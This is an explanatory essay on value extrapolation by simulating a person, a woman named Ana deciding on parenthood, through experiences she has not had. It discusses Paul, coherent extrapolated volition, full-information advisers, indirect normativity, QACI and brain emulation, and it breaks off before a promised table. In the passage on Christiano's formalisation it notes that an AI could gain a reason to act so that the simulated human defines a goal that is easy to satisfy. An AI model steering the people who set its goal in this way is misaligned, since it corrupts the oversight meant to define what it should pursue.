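# Simulating People Living Through Experiences to Learn What They Would Value

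## What the proposal is and why anyone would want it

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or more time to reflect. It is relevant to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people would want, because people often ask for things they would not ask for if they knew more. Most versions improve the person's information or reasoning. In a more ambitious version that adds to her experience, an AI would build a simulated version of her, put it through something she has never experienced, such as raising a child or losing a religious faith, and record what it values afterwards.

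The case for simulation is that some values form only through experience, so a person cannot consult them beforehand. Ana, for example, is 31 and does not know whether she wants a child. She can find out what childcare costs in her city and how often babies wake, but not how much her work will matter to her once she has a four-year-old, because she would learn that only by becoming a mother. Under the proposal, an AI would simulate ten years of parenthood for her 1,000 times and report what the simulated Anas came to value.

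### Two kinds of transformation

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, distinguishes two things an experience can do to a person. An epistemically transformative experience teaches her what something is like when, in practice, she could not have learned it any other way. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is a small example. Paul borrows David Lewis's point that no lesson, however thorough, can replace tasting it. Hearing that it resembles Marmite, for example, helps only someone who has eaten Marmite.

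A personally transformative experience changes a person's core values. Rebecca Chan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, retells a case from Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist stands to inherit an aristocratic fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. His problem is that he may no longer want what he wants now once he owns the fortune, even if he already knows what wealth is like.

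Having a first child, on Paul's account, usually does both, and each kind of change obstructs a choice at a different point. Standard decision theory gives an act A the value

V(A) = Σ p(S) · U(AS)

where S runs over the possible states of the world, p(S) is the probability that the person assigns to each, and U(AS) is the value to her of doing A in that state. For Ana, A is having a child, and one state might be that the baby sleeps well and her partner stays.

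If Ana wants to choose by what parenthood would be like for her, then according to Paul, epistemic transformation leaves her with no rational basis for assigning any value to U, not even a rough one. Rules for choosing under ignorance do not help either. Maximin, for example, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. It does not require probabilities, but Ana would still have to know how bad the outcomes are.

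A personal transformation changes a person's utilities, so U differs before and after it. Richard Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* uses three cases to work out which utilities should count. Someone who loves Disney's water parks, but knows that she will not in 20 years, should not pay £100 today to join a 20-year waiting list for one, because her later values should decide. A liberal who expects to become illiberal about immigration, and who can fix now the policy that her country will follow in 20 years, should go by her present values, since she regards the later ones as mistaken. In the third case, someone is choosing between a deepening friendship and a dream job abroad. Pettigrew counts both her present and later values here, and how long she will hold each matters a good deal.

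Parenthood seems most like the friendship example. People value having a child in their lives even when they are not with the child, and neither their earlier nor their later values are plainly mistaken. If that is right, Ana needs to take her later values into account when making the choice that would produce them.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa dispute Paul's premise in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). They argue that a person can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience in advance, partly from its resemblance to familiar experiences. They also imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience nobody can describe, and it seems reasonable to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that someone who looks because others had a good experience is not choosing by what the experience is like, and that in a choice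 as personal as motherhood she has to assign the values herself. That is a real objection to letting anyone else's figures settle Ana's decision. But it doesn't rule out that Ana could learn how much she would value motherhood without learning what it is like, and a simulation only has to provide that estimate of value.

### Why telling is not enough

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), presents the best-known scheme for value extrapolation and starts with a much easier case than Ana's. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is still for box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The extrapolation is easy to overlook because a Fred who knew this would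 be so similar to the actual one.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everyone. An AI would act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes converge and otherwise leave options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, reserves the scheme for a very advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it, and advises against using the scheme for a first attempt.

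Arbital lists three core directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better knowledge of oneself, with some added self-control. The list does not include living through experiences. Much of the older philosophical work on ideal advisers also omits this, defining a person's good by what a fully informed version of her would recommend. Yudkowsky's original text comes closer because it includes growing up, which people do by living. In answer to a question, he also mentions seeing what someone's opinion would be after fifty more years of life.

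He also saw that cases quickly become harder than the one with Fred's boxes. He imagines that Fred instead belongs to a remote people who have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, not just a single fact. Different possible Freds would write different programs, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognise any of those Freds as himself.

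Ana's case is harder still. Fred could in principle get his education from lessons, but if Paul and Lewis are right, lessons can't teach Ana what she lacks. What she would learn also depends on how her life goes, whereas the location of a diamond is a fixed fact. Ten years with a healthy child and a steady partner are a different experience from ten years with a sick child and a divorce, and they may leave her caring about different things.

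We say Fred really wants box B partly because he would be disappointed on opening A and satisfied on opening B. This check is also weaker for Ana's choice about having a child. Paul notes sociological evidence that having a child can change a parent's preferences so that parenthood satisfies the new ones. A mother who is glad of her daughter and a childless woman who is glad of her freedom can then both be content, which does not show which life Ana wanted at 31.

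Alignment researchers have encountered the same problem while considering how AI should assist people. An AI can allow for a user's false beliefs by aiming at what she would prefer if better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution because it avoids the question of how to assist someone whose informed preferences themselves change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an AI aligned to a person's preferences at one moment risks misrepresenting her longer-term commitments. Someone who wants an AI to serve Ana over her lifetime therefore has some reason to look for a way to see beyond her current preferences.

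### The procedure in five steps

Paul herself notes that a person could use decision theory after all if a perfect physical duplicate of them had the child and then told them how to value the outcomes. But she calls this science fiction and irrelevant to real choices. She also doubts that the duplicate's report would be enough for the person to know what having a child is like.

The simulation proposal aims to build what the science fiction describes, but with a computed duplicate instead of a physical one. In this report, "the original" means the living Ana, "the counterpart" means the simulated Ana, and "a run" means one simulation of the experience from start to finish.

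1. *Build a counterpart of the original.* Yudkowsky imagines the AI working from a complete readout of a brain or from an approximate model of a mind. The difficulty is fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation has to reproduce the processes by which Ana would change. More detail brings a moral problem with it, since a detailed enough counterpart might itself be a person.

2. *Place it in the experience.* Parenthood needs a child, and most likely a partner, grandparents and an employer too. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person that someone would become alone in a padded cell. So the AI must supply a cast of other people, who raise the same questions of detail and moral standing as the counterpart does. It must also settle whether the counterpart may know that none of this is real.

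3. *Run it.* Ana's AI does so 1,000 times because one course would show only one way that things might go. Suppose that 600 counterparts end up placing the child above everything else, 300 miss their old work badly, and 100 fit neither description. Yudkowsky's word for unpredictability of this sort is spread. The AI has to say whether the split reflects chance events, gaps in its knowledge of Ana, or something unsettled in Ana herself.

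4. *Read out the values.* The AI turns the counterpart's answers, or its internal state, into a claim about the original. Calling a process a read-out does not make it one. Yudkowsky jokes that he could apply the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to replacing Fred with a potted plant and decoding the waving leaves. The hard part is checking the claim, because the real Ana has not lived the life that would confirm it.

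5. *Use the result.* Ana might treat the report as advice, or an AI might act on it without asking her. Here Pettigrew's question returns, since 600 devoted counterparts do not establish that the values of a possible later Ana should outweigh those of the present one. The report may also push her towards the life that it describes. Yudkowsky's rule for humans who help other humans is cautious: they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. He thought that different precautions would apply to a superhuman AI, and it is not obvious which of them Ana should accept.

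### What simulation would add to the alternatives

It would be easier for the AI to describe Ana's future to her, including the school run and the state of her relationship. But even an accurate description might not teach her what that life would be like, just as Lewis could not know what Vegemite tastes like without trying it. To write an accurate description, the AI would also need to have already worked out what Ana wants to know, such as whether she will still care about promotion.

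Ana could ask parents, who have actually gone through the change, but they can only report on their own lives. Paul reviewed the research in 2015 and described the evidence as mixed. It suggested that parents with children at home have lower life satisfaction on average, though some studies found higher satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Even a well-established average might not hold for Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an invented example, following Sarah Moss, in which half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will decline one does not know that her own chance is one half. Surveying parents who are more like Ana would help, and with enough data it might help a lot, but the survey still wouldn't include her own response to parenthood.

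Ana could also learn what motherhood is like for her by having the child, but then it would be too late to use the answer in deciding whether to have it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on "big decisions" preceded Paul's, suggested easing into such changes and keeping a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Parenthood allows little of this. Ana can learn to change nappies by looking after a nephew, but Paul denies that this would teach her what having her own child would be like for her. If Ana had the child, she would also experience only one course of events, with no childless decade to compare it with, and she might no longer have the concerns that made her ask.

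A simulation would let Ana explore many courses her life could take while she is still 31 and free to decline them. It is useful only if the simulated Ana changes as she would. Predicting from the records of 10,000 mothers that women like Ana end up glad amounts to asking other people, even if the AI's makers call it a simulation. The alternative is to build a working model of Ana and simulate how broken nights, money worries and attachment to one particular child would change her. Real systems could fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much of Ana's own process of change they reproduce.

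## How proposals set up the run and read values out of it

Even an AI that could simulate Ana faithfully would need to know what the simulated Ana should live through, for how long, and which values to read from the simulation at the end. Several philosophers faced similar questions before anyone proposed a simulation, because they wanted to define a person's good as whatever a better-informed version of her would want.

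### Advisers who know each life from the inside

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) retraces how that definition developed. If whatever a person desires is good for her, then a strong drug is good for someone who wants it and knows nothing about its long-term effects. It seems better to ask what she would desire with full information. But a fully informed person has different needs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the times. Her fully informed self would already know the times and so wouldn't want to look them up.

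The philosopher Peter Railton dealt with this in 1986 by turning the informed self into an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors in reasoning.

The "vividly" requirement is demanding. Shemmer points out that to choose between two films, a person needs to know how each would affect her, and only someone who has seen them knows that. By the same reasoning, Ana's adviser has to know from the inside what ten years with a child, and ten years without one, would be like for her.

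Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. He objected to both of the obvious ways an adviser could get the experience.

In the serial design, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But living one life can leave her unable to live the next as the original person would. If Ana's adviser spends a childless decade first, she then becomes a mother with memories of ten years of freedom, which the real Ana, having a baby at 31, would not have. If the adviser raises a daughter first, she may spend her childless decade missing that daughter. The order changes what she learns, and either way she does not live both of the lives Ana is choosing between.

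The amnesia design removes the order effects by having the adviser forget each life before living the next, then regain all the memories at the end. Sobel thought this the most plausible design but doubted that the adviser could judge anything once her memories came back. Suddenly recalling a decade of motherhood may be very unlike having lived it, particularly for someone who also recalls hundreds of other decades. Her outlook at that point differs so much from the one she had as a mother that she may misjudge what motherhood was worth to her.

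She might also go mad. Requiring her to be sane doesn't obviously help, because anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her might go mad under the procedure. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel traces the problem to the idealisation itself, because it removes limits that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a related objection, that the idea of such an adviser may be incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates this by noting that someone can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because eating either one doesn't change her tastes. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because each life develops or stifles the sensibilities she would need to appreciate the other. An adviser who fully appreciated both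 would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but do not rule out one who knows everything the person herself is capable of knowing.

How reliable the adviser in the simulation proposal must be depends on its purpose. Railton's theory uses the adviser to define a person's good, so it needs a clear and plausible answer in every case. crazy88 and the co-author argue that extrapolating one person's volition is a way for an AI to find out what she values, and an estimate can be useful even when it is sometimes wrong.

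Instead of using a single adviser, the AI can also copy Ana at 31 and have each copy live one life. No copy then has to remember or forget another life, which avoids the order effects and the amnesia. But no copy can compare the lives, because one knows only motherhood and another only a childless decade. The comparison has to be made during the read-out, which therefore faces many of the problems that made Sobel's adviser so hard to build.

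### From fifty years of growing up to a single number

The first question in Yudkowsky's list about CEV was how anyone could extrapolate what people would think. Yudkowsky meant to do it by modeling each individual mind. The questioner had asked whether the AI would instead extend trends in what humans have wanted so far. The ideal Yudkowsky describes is to insert new knowledge into a mind, have the person think for a year, and see what her opinion would be after growing up for fifty years.

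The AI would estimate the result without having to carry out the run, using as much detail as the estimate needed. Yudkowsky expects that many fine details would only add to the spread. He cares most about defining the ideal clearly enough that its result is a question of fact, about which an AI can be more or less right. On this reading, the run is a standard for judging a prediction. Ana's AI could predict what she would think at 81 without simulating every day until then.

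For someone in Ana's position, fifty years of growing up might or might not include a child, and Yudkowsky doesn't say who decides whether it does.

Later schemes try to state the ideal in mathematics. They belong to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the AI's designers specify a process for working out what is valuable and leave the answer to the process. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact form. For a possible world w, let

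U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI should then take the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | do(a)], where E is the expected value and do(a) means that the AI performs a. This has the same form as the standard formula that Paul says Ana cannot fill in, except that the utilities come from a version of her who has finished reflecting.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition exact. To his knowledge, the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He imagines a particular human in a hypothetical setting, with a computer to help her. The process ends in a number, which is the utility that the AI tries to raise. The goal is precise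 in the sense that someone could write a program that would output this number after running for an extremely long time. Nobody expects to run the program, so the AI has to reason about what it would output.

An AI could become powerful well before it could reason reliably about something so abstract. A subtler danger is that the simulated human may try to work out what the AI outside is doing, perhaps because she thinks this will help her define a good goal. The AI's behaviour then affects her answer, which gives the AI a reason to behave in ways that lead her to a goal that is easy to satisfy. She could refuse to think about the AI, but she might no longer want to refuse after a very long deliberation.

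Tamsin Leake's later proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses a shorter run. A real person receives a question as a block of data, works on it for a limited time and records an answer. The AI must then determine what she would have recorded if the block had contained a different question. The answer from one interval can go into the question for another, so deliberation can be long without anyone having to live through all of it in one stretch.

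| Version | Who goes through the run | For how long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's serial design | One adviser, who remembers every life | All the available lives, in turn | Advice to the original |
| Sobel's amnesia design | One adviser, who forgets each life before the next | The same, followed by the return of her memories | Advice to the original |
| Yudkowsky's CEV | The original, with more knowledge and maturity | Ideally a year of thought and fifty years of growing up | Her later opinion, which the AI estimates |
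| Christiano's formalisation | A particular human with a computer | An extremely long computation that nobody has to run | A number for the AI to raise |
| QACI | A person answering a question | A limited interval, which others can follow | The answer that she would have recorded |

Christiano's scheme and QACI both simulate a person thinking, but neither puts that person through motherhood. If Ana were the simulated person, she would have the same gap in her knowledge as she does now, unless she used her computer to build a counterpart and have it raise a child. Somebody would still have to design that run, though the schemes let a more reflective Ana do it, which is probably an improvement.

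### Verdicts, choices and present values

Suppose the run has gone well, and a counterpart of Ana is 41 and has a nine-year-old daughter, Mia. The AI could ask this counterpart for a verdict, infer her values from what she did over the ten years, or judge her life by the values of the 31-year-old Ana.

**Asking for a verdict** is the simplest of these, and the wording matters a lot. Ana would learn little from a yes to "Are you glad you had Mia?", since a childless counterpart might be just as glad of her freedom. In Railton's version, the AI would ask what the counterpart wants the 31-year-old Ana to want.

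Shemmer doubts that this is enough. Someone who wants leisure for himself may want his neighbour to work hard, but that isn't evidence of what is good for the neighbour. The adviser has to adjust her desires to fit the original, and Railton doesn't specify how. Requiring her to be benevolent makes the definition circular, because being benevolent to someone means wanting what is good for them. The circularity matters less if an AI only needs an estimate, because a counterpart of Ana presumably has a rough idea of what being kind to Ana involves, but the AI still has to trust the counterpart's judgement without being able to check it.

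A counterpart's verdict also depends on the life she is used to when she gives it. Sobel worried that an adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might look at the original's ordinary life and conclude that the original would be better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky suggests that this comes from the known tendency of people to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, typically about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly.

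The same quirk would affect the Anas. An Ana who is a mother would see a childless life as the loss of Mia, while a childless Ana would see motherhood as the loss of her freedom. If losses count double, each will refuse to swap unless the other life offers more than twice what she would give up. Yudkowsky proposes converting judgements about gains and losses into judgements about outcomes before relying on them. That seems right, but it means the AI would be correcting the Anas' judgements as well as collecting them.

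**Inferring values from choices** avoids leading questions. The AI watches what the counterpart does when a promotion clashes with Mia's bedtime. But choices depend on beliefs as well as values, as Fred's choice of box A did. Yudkowsky proposes separating the two, substituting the AI's better beliefs and running the decision again.

Choices also depend on circumstances. If the counterpart turns down the promotion, she may care more about bedtime than about rank, or she may have refused only because the nursery closes at six. A simulation can test this more easily than observation of actual parents can, because the AI can rerun that year with a nursery that stays open until eight. Separating values from beliefs is harder, because habits, beliefs and feelings are mixed together in human decisions and there is no stored list of values for the AI to consult.

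There may also be no stable preference to find. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. Yudkowsky calls this kind of contradiction a muddle. If Ana's counterparts all envied the life they didn't choose, their choices would accurately reflect that envy but wouldn't help her decide.

**Judging by present values** means that the AI uses a model of Ana's values at 31 to evaluate the simulated decade. As Yudkowsky points out, a person's present values can include caring whether her later desires are satisfied, even desires she doesn't have yet. She may also want to become a different sort of person. Rosati argued that full-information theories tie people too closely to their current motives to help them decide whom to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed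 judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ana wishes she were more patient, her present values can count in favor of a run in which motherhood makes her so.

Present Ana doesn't know what the decade was like. She could judge from a description, but if Paul is right, it would leave out what she most needs. The AI could instead give its model of her the memories, but then her values might change as the counterpart's did, and she would no longer be the judge the AI wanted. This is a smaller version of Sobel's amnesia problem.

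### The heroin case

Yudkowsky's comment on the post includes a case on which these methods give different answers. He imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and has no doubt that it is a great idea. This version has the experience that the actual Yudkowsky lacks, but Yudkowsky does not want an AI to treat the predicted craving as a reason to give him heroin.

A verdict fails the test because the addict sincerely recommends heroin and knows from experience what it is like. Rewording the question as Railton would may not help, because the addict could believe he was being kind in wanting his earlier self to have heroin.

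The choices of Yudkowsky's addict seem no better as evidence of his values, since he buys heroin whenever he can. Some addicts pay for treatment or give their money to a relative so that they can't spend it, and an AI that noticed this would record a conflict. But Yudkowsky's addict wants heroin wholeheartedly, so the AI would infer a strong and consistent preference for it.

Judging by present values gives the right answer, because the sober Yudkowsky looks at the addict's life, predicts the craving correctly and gives it no weight as a reason. Yudkowsky leans towards this approach. He wants a model of how his current values would judge future experiences, one that cares about his future selves without "direct empathy", by which he means taking on their impulses at full strength. He admits that this moves Sobel's problem without solving it, since nobody has said how to build such a judge.

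If Ana's present values are used to judge her counterpart's, they could reject motherhood as well as heroin. At 31, she may give little weight to the needs of a child who does not exist. If she discounts her counterpart's devotion to Mia as she would an addict's craving, she can learn about sleep and money from the simulation, but not that something else might come to matter more to her. Rosati's other objection, that an adviser with more empathy than the original person may want things the original doesn't care about, raises the same problem. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely lists her friends' faults. Her adviser feels how much this hurts them and wants her to stop, but she doesn't feel it and sees no reason to. Judging by her present values would favor her view over the adviser's, yet it is hard to believe that the adviser has learned nothing.

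### Learning or conditioning

The AI needs a way to tell the empathetic adviser from the addict. Both have had an experience that the original person hasn't, and both now want something new.

One possible test is whether the process would have worked regardless of its content. If a certain flickering pattern could make someone believe anything at all, we shouldn't trust a belief it produces. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this test and finds that it rules out too much. People grow attached to whichever town they grew up in and whichever family they have. Ana would presumably have loved another child just as she loves Mia, so the test would treat a mother's love as brainwashing. It also misses cases such as a novel Carlsmith imagines, free of falsehoods and errors of logic, that reliably turns altruists into egoists. The novel works because of what it says, so it passes the test,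 but the altruist still doesn't know whether reading it would enlighten or corrupt her.

Looking at the mechanism doesn't settle the matter either. In another of his examples, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard doing so as the highest good, because their brains receive strong reward signals. Travel and romantic love produce the same kind of signals, and parenthood very likely does too.

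Yudkowsky's notion of distance looks more promising. He calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if it would take extended education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect, and long-distance if her present self finds it incomprehensible. Argument won't make a sober person see that he should take up heroin; only the drug does that. So the AI might accept a new value only if argument and education could, in principle, have led the original person to it. This would exclude the addict's values, but it would also exclude the cases that the simulation is for, because if Paul is right, argument can't give Ana a mother's outlook either.

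Shemmer proposes a weaker test that works better. The adviser should give only advice that she could in principle justify to the original, because any other advice would be an imposition. The original need not understand the justification herself, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could understand it.

If Ana has a sister who is as ambitious as she is and has two children, the sister could listen to the counterpart explain why rank matters less to her at 41 and say whether the explanation makes sense or sounds like exhaustion. For heroin, a former addict would be a natural choice, because he knows the high and is unlikely to recommend it. The test depends on choosing the right people, since current users would approve the addict's advice. It also works only for changes that other people have gone through and can view with some distance, so it suits parenthood better than anything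 really new.

The test also limits what the counterpart may recommend. Shemmer describes a fully informed self who goes through a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require, and who now wants the original self to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from the original's point of view, and Shemmer thinks this limits what the informed self could justifiably want for him. Much of the counterpart's devotion to Mia is probably like this. Her reasons for loving Mia are good, but they don't show that Ana, who has no Mia, is making a mistake if she remains childless.

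The AI could therefore split its report in two. One part would cover the counterpart's findings that Ana already counts as reasons, such as how she copes with broken nights and whether she resents her partner for sleeping through them. Ana can use these much as she would use any good forecast. The other part would describe the new attachment, how it formed, and what the sister thought of it. Ana can then decide how far to defer to a person who would have that attachment.

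As another precaution, Yudkowsky suggests listening more readily to a distant future self who says "don't" than to one who says "do". If distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today could grasp, that would be a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. By this rule, Ana should give the 300 counterparts who badly miss their old work more weight than their number alone would justify. But the rule works best when doing nothing is safe, and if Ana waits long enough, she will have decided against having a child. A counterpart who regrets being childless is therefore also saying "don't".

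### Whether any procedure is the right one

Comparing methods by how many mistakes they make assumes that there is a correct answer for them to miss, and Carlsmith doubts that there always is. He questions the view that a person's true values are whatever an idealised version of her would value. If people's goals were written down inside them, anyone could check whether an idealisation had preserved those goals. They aren't, so on this view an answer is correct because the procedure produces it. Its defenders then have to explain why one procedure has that authority and others don't.

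Full information alone can't determine what a person would value. People who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values, and even someone who knows all the facts must still settle conflicts between the things they care about. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants the universe to contain an intricate play of light among tiny mirrors, can't explain why to the present Carlsmith, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong, and suspects there may be no answer.

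If the person picks the procedure herself, using her current values, reflection could never correct her current opinion about how to reflect. She may also be as torn about that as she is about everything else. Asking which procedure her idealised self would pick is circular, because identifying that self already requires a procedure. Her approval of a procedure after going through it proves little either, because a thoroughly brainwashed person would also be convinced that she now saw the truth.

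The best reply is to treat the procedure as a guide to value rather than a definition of it. Many different idealisations will probably agree on a good deal. Carlsmith notes, for example, that hardly any plausible version of him wants to spend his life eating bricks. If almost all versions reject something, that is strong evidence against it. The steps can also be small, with each slightly wiser self approving the next step before anyone takes it, so nobody has to trust a galaxy-sized brain at the outset. This is a good answer for an AI that mainly needs to avoid disasters.

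It helps Ana less. Her counterparts divide 600, 300 and 100, so small changes to the procedure could easily change the result. A counterpart whose child is two may answer differently from one whose child is eighteen, and the three read-outs may give different results for each of them. No fact about Ana determines which age is the right one to ask at. She could fix the settings before she sees any results, so that she isn't tempted to pick the ones that give the answer she hoped for. But if the result then struck her as monstrous, she would have some reason to think she had chosen the wrong settings, and she would have to judge for herself whether her reaction was insight or just disappointment.

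## How much detail the simulation needs

A model can closely resemble Ana when a run starts and still change in ways she would not, in which case any reading of its values would mislead her. Her tastes and opinions might be enough to predict how she will vote next spring, but not what three years of broken sleep would do to her ambitions. So how much detail the AI needs depends on what causes people's values to change and which of those causes a model can safely leave out.

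### Four kinds of model

The least detailed option is a *statistical predictor*. It needs records of many other people, such as mothers who described their priorities before and after having a child. Given Ana's age, job and relationship, it might predict that 60% of women like her come to put the child first. The calculation doesn't represent anyone losing sleep or holding a baby, but the mothers in the records did both, so the averages include the effects, even those no scientist has identified. Like a survey of parents, the predictor misses whatever is peculiar to Ana's response.

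A *trait model* describes Ana with numbers for her patience, her ambition and how much she values time alone, and includes her beliefs about things like the cost of childcare. The data could come from questionnaires, interviews and her past choices. The model should predict fairly well whether she would accept a longer commute for a better job, because she has made similar choices before. But parenthood might change the numbers themselves, and a list of traits doesn't determine how. The modeller has to add a rule, such as "a first child lowers ambition by a fifth", and will probably take it from other mothers' records. Although the trait model describes Ana in more detail than the statistical predictor, it then predicts her change no better.

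A language model trained on Ana's diary has the same weakness, which is harder to notice because the model sounds like her. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a diary model to explain the difference between simulation and emulation. A simulation, as the report defines it, matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A question about Ana's life at 41 would also go beyond the model's data, and in this case there is no real memory to check the answer against.

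A *psychological model* would reproduce how Ana thinks and feels from day to day. She might lie awake worrying about the rent, snap at her partner, feel guilty, and find the next morning that the baby's smile matters more to her than an email from her manager. After a few thousand such days, her priorities would have shifted. To build this model, the AI would need months of recordings of Ana's moods and reactions, and a theory of how such episodes leave lasting changes. Psychologists have theories about parts of the process, but none complete enough to simulate ten years. A good model could predict changes specific to Ana and show how they came about, which would help her judge whether her counterpart had learned something or was just exhausted. It would still leave out any cause that the theory omits.

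The most detailed option is an *emulation* of Ana's brain, connected to a simulated body in a simulated home. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out this research programme in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They suggest that the builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, but would not need to understand the brain as a whole. If they are right, the emulation would come to love its children for the same reasons Ana would, even if nobody knows what all those reasons are. It would leave out anything below its chosen level of detail, and anything in the body or the home that its builders did not include.

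Nobody knows how fine that level has to be. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness might depend on the particular hardware of the brain, such as the way information passes between electrical and chemical form. A conscious emulation might then need detail finer than whole neurons. But a coarser model might still predict the values Ana would have, whether or not it felt anything.

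### What parenthood does to the body

Parenthood is a hard case for the two middle kinds of model because so much of it is physical. Oestrogen and progesterone rise steeply during pregnancy. After the birth, the mother sleeps little for months and spends hours a day holding and feeding the baby. By the time the child is nine, her mother has repeated the same acts of care thousands of times. Any of these could change what Ana cares about without giving her a reason she would recognise.

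Animal research gives some idea of the sequence. According to *Do Pregnancy-Induced Brain Changes Reverse?*, hormonal changes during pregnancy and around birth first modify the maternal circuit, a set of brain regions that includes areas involved in reward and social processing. The mother's contact with her pups then modifies it further. Both the hormonal changes and the contact are critical to starting and maintaining maternal care.

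To look for similar changes in women, researchers scan them before they conceive. *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity* (2022) followed 40 women through a first pregnancy and compared them with 40 childless women who did not become pregnant. The study had sessions before conception, in late pregnancy, after the birth and about a year later, with brain scans at all but the second. At the start, the two groups did not differ in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies. By the first session after the birth, the mothers' grey matter had changed in a clearly different way from the other women's, and the pattern was symmetrical across the two halves of the brain. Other research suggests that the change is mostly a loss of volume. Science Media Centre Spain describes a study of more than 1,000 women in which cortical grey matter fell during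 both puberty and pregnancy but not significantly at menopause.

A second pregnancy changes the brain somewhat differently from a first. *The effects of a second pregnancy on women's brain structure and function* covers 110 women, some having a first child, some a second and some none. Two brain networks that changed in first-time mothers changed less in second-time mothers, while networks involved in movement and in attention to the outside world changed more. In both groups of mothers, the structural changes were related to attachment to the baby and to depression around the time of birth. A single rule for how pregnancy changes the brain would therefore be wrong for some mothers, because the effect depends partly on what a woman's brain has already been through.

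This research is far from showing that hormones give mothers new values. It measures tissue volume and questionnaire scores. In *Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions*, mothers' brain volume was associated with the hormone estradiol only at six weeks after birth, and with attachment only later. At 12 weeks, women with better attachment had more grey matter in some regions, but at 24 weeks, women who were less hostile towards their babies had less grey matter in others. Scans like these can't show how devoted a mother is. Fathers and adoptive parents also rearrange their lives around their children without having been pregnant.

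The effects of pregnancy are hard to separate from those of living with a child. *Traces of Parenthood but Not Pregnancy Loss* used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health database, and found signs of having had children but not of having lost a pregnancy. But women who lose a pregnancy usually miss both the hormonal changes of late pregnancy and the years of living with the child, so either could explain the result.

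These uncertainties affect the four models differently. The statistical predictor works without resolving them, because the mothers in its records had both the hormones and the children. The trait and psychological models include hormones only if someone adds them, and that person would have to know how hormones affect Ana's values, which the studies have not established.

An emulation could include them without such a theory, but perhaps not at the level of detail its proponents intend. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants thought emulation would require a level between 4, a network of spiking neurons, and 6, which adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Gene expression appears only at level 7. Oestrogen and progesterone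 act partly by switching genes on and off, so an emulation at level 6 would need a simplified rule for how nine months of exposure to them changes a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that an emulation can reproduce behaviour accurately with only the brain and some parts of the body. For pregnancy, those parts would have to include the ovaries and the placenta, or at least a good record of what they release.

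### How far brain emulation has come

The 2008 roadmap called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology". Since then, researchers have made the most progress on very small brains, producing complete connectomes (maps of every neuron and the connections between them) for a worm and a fly. The figures in the table come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

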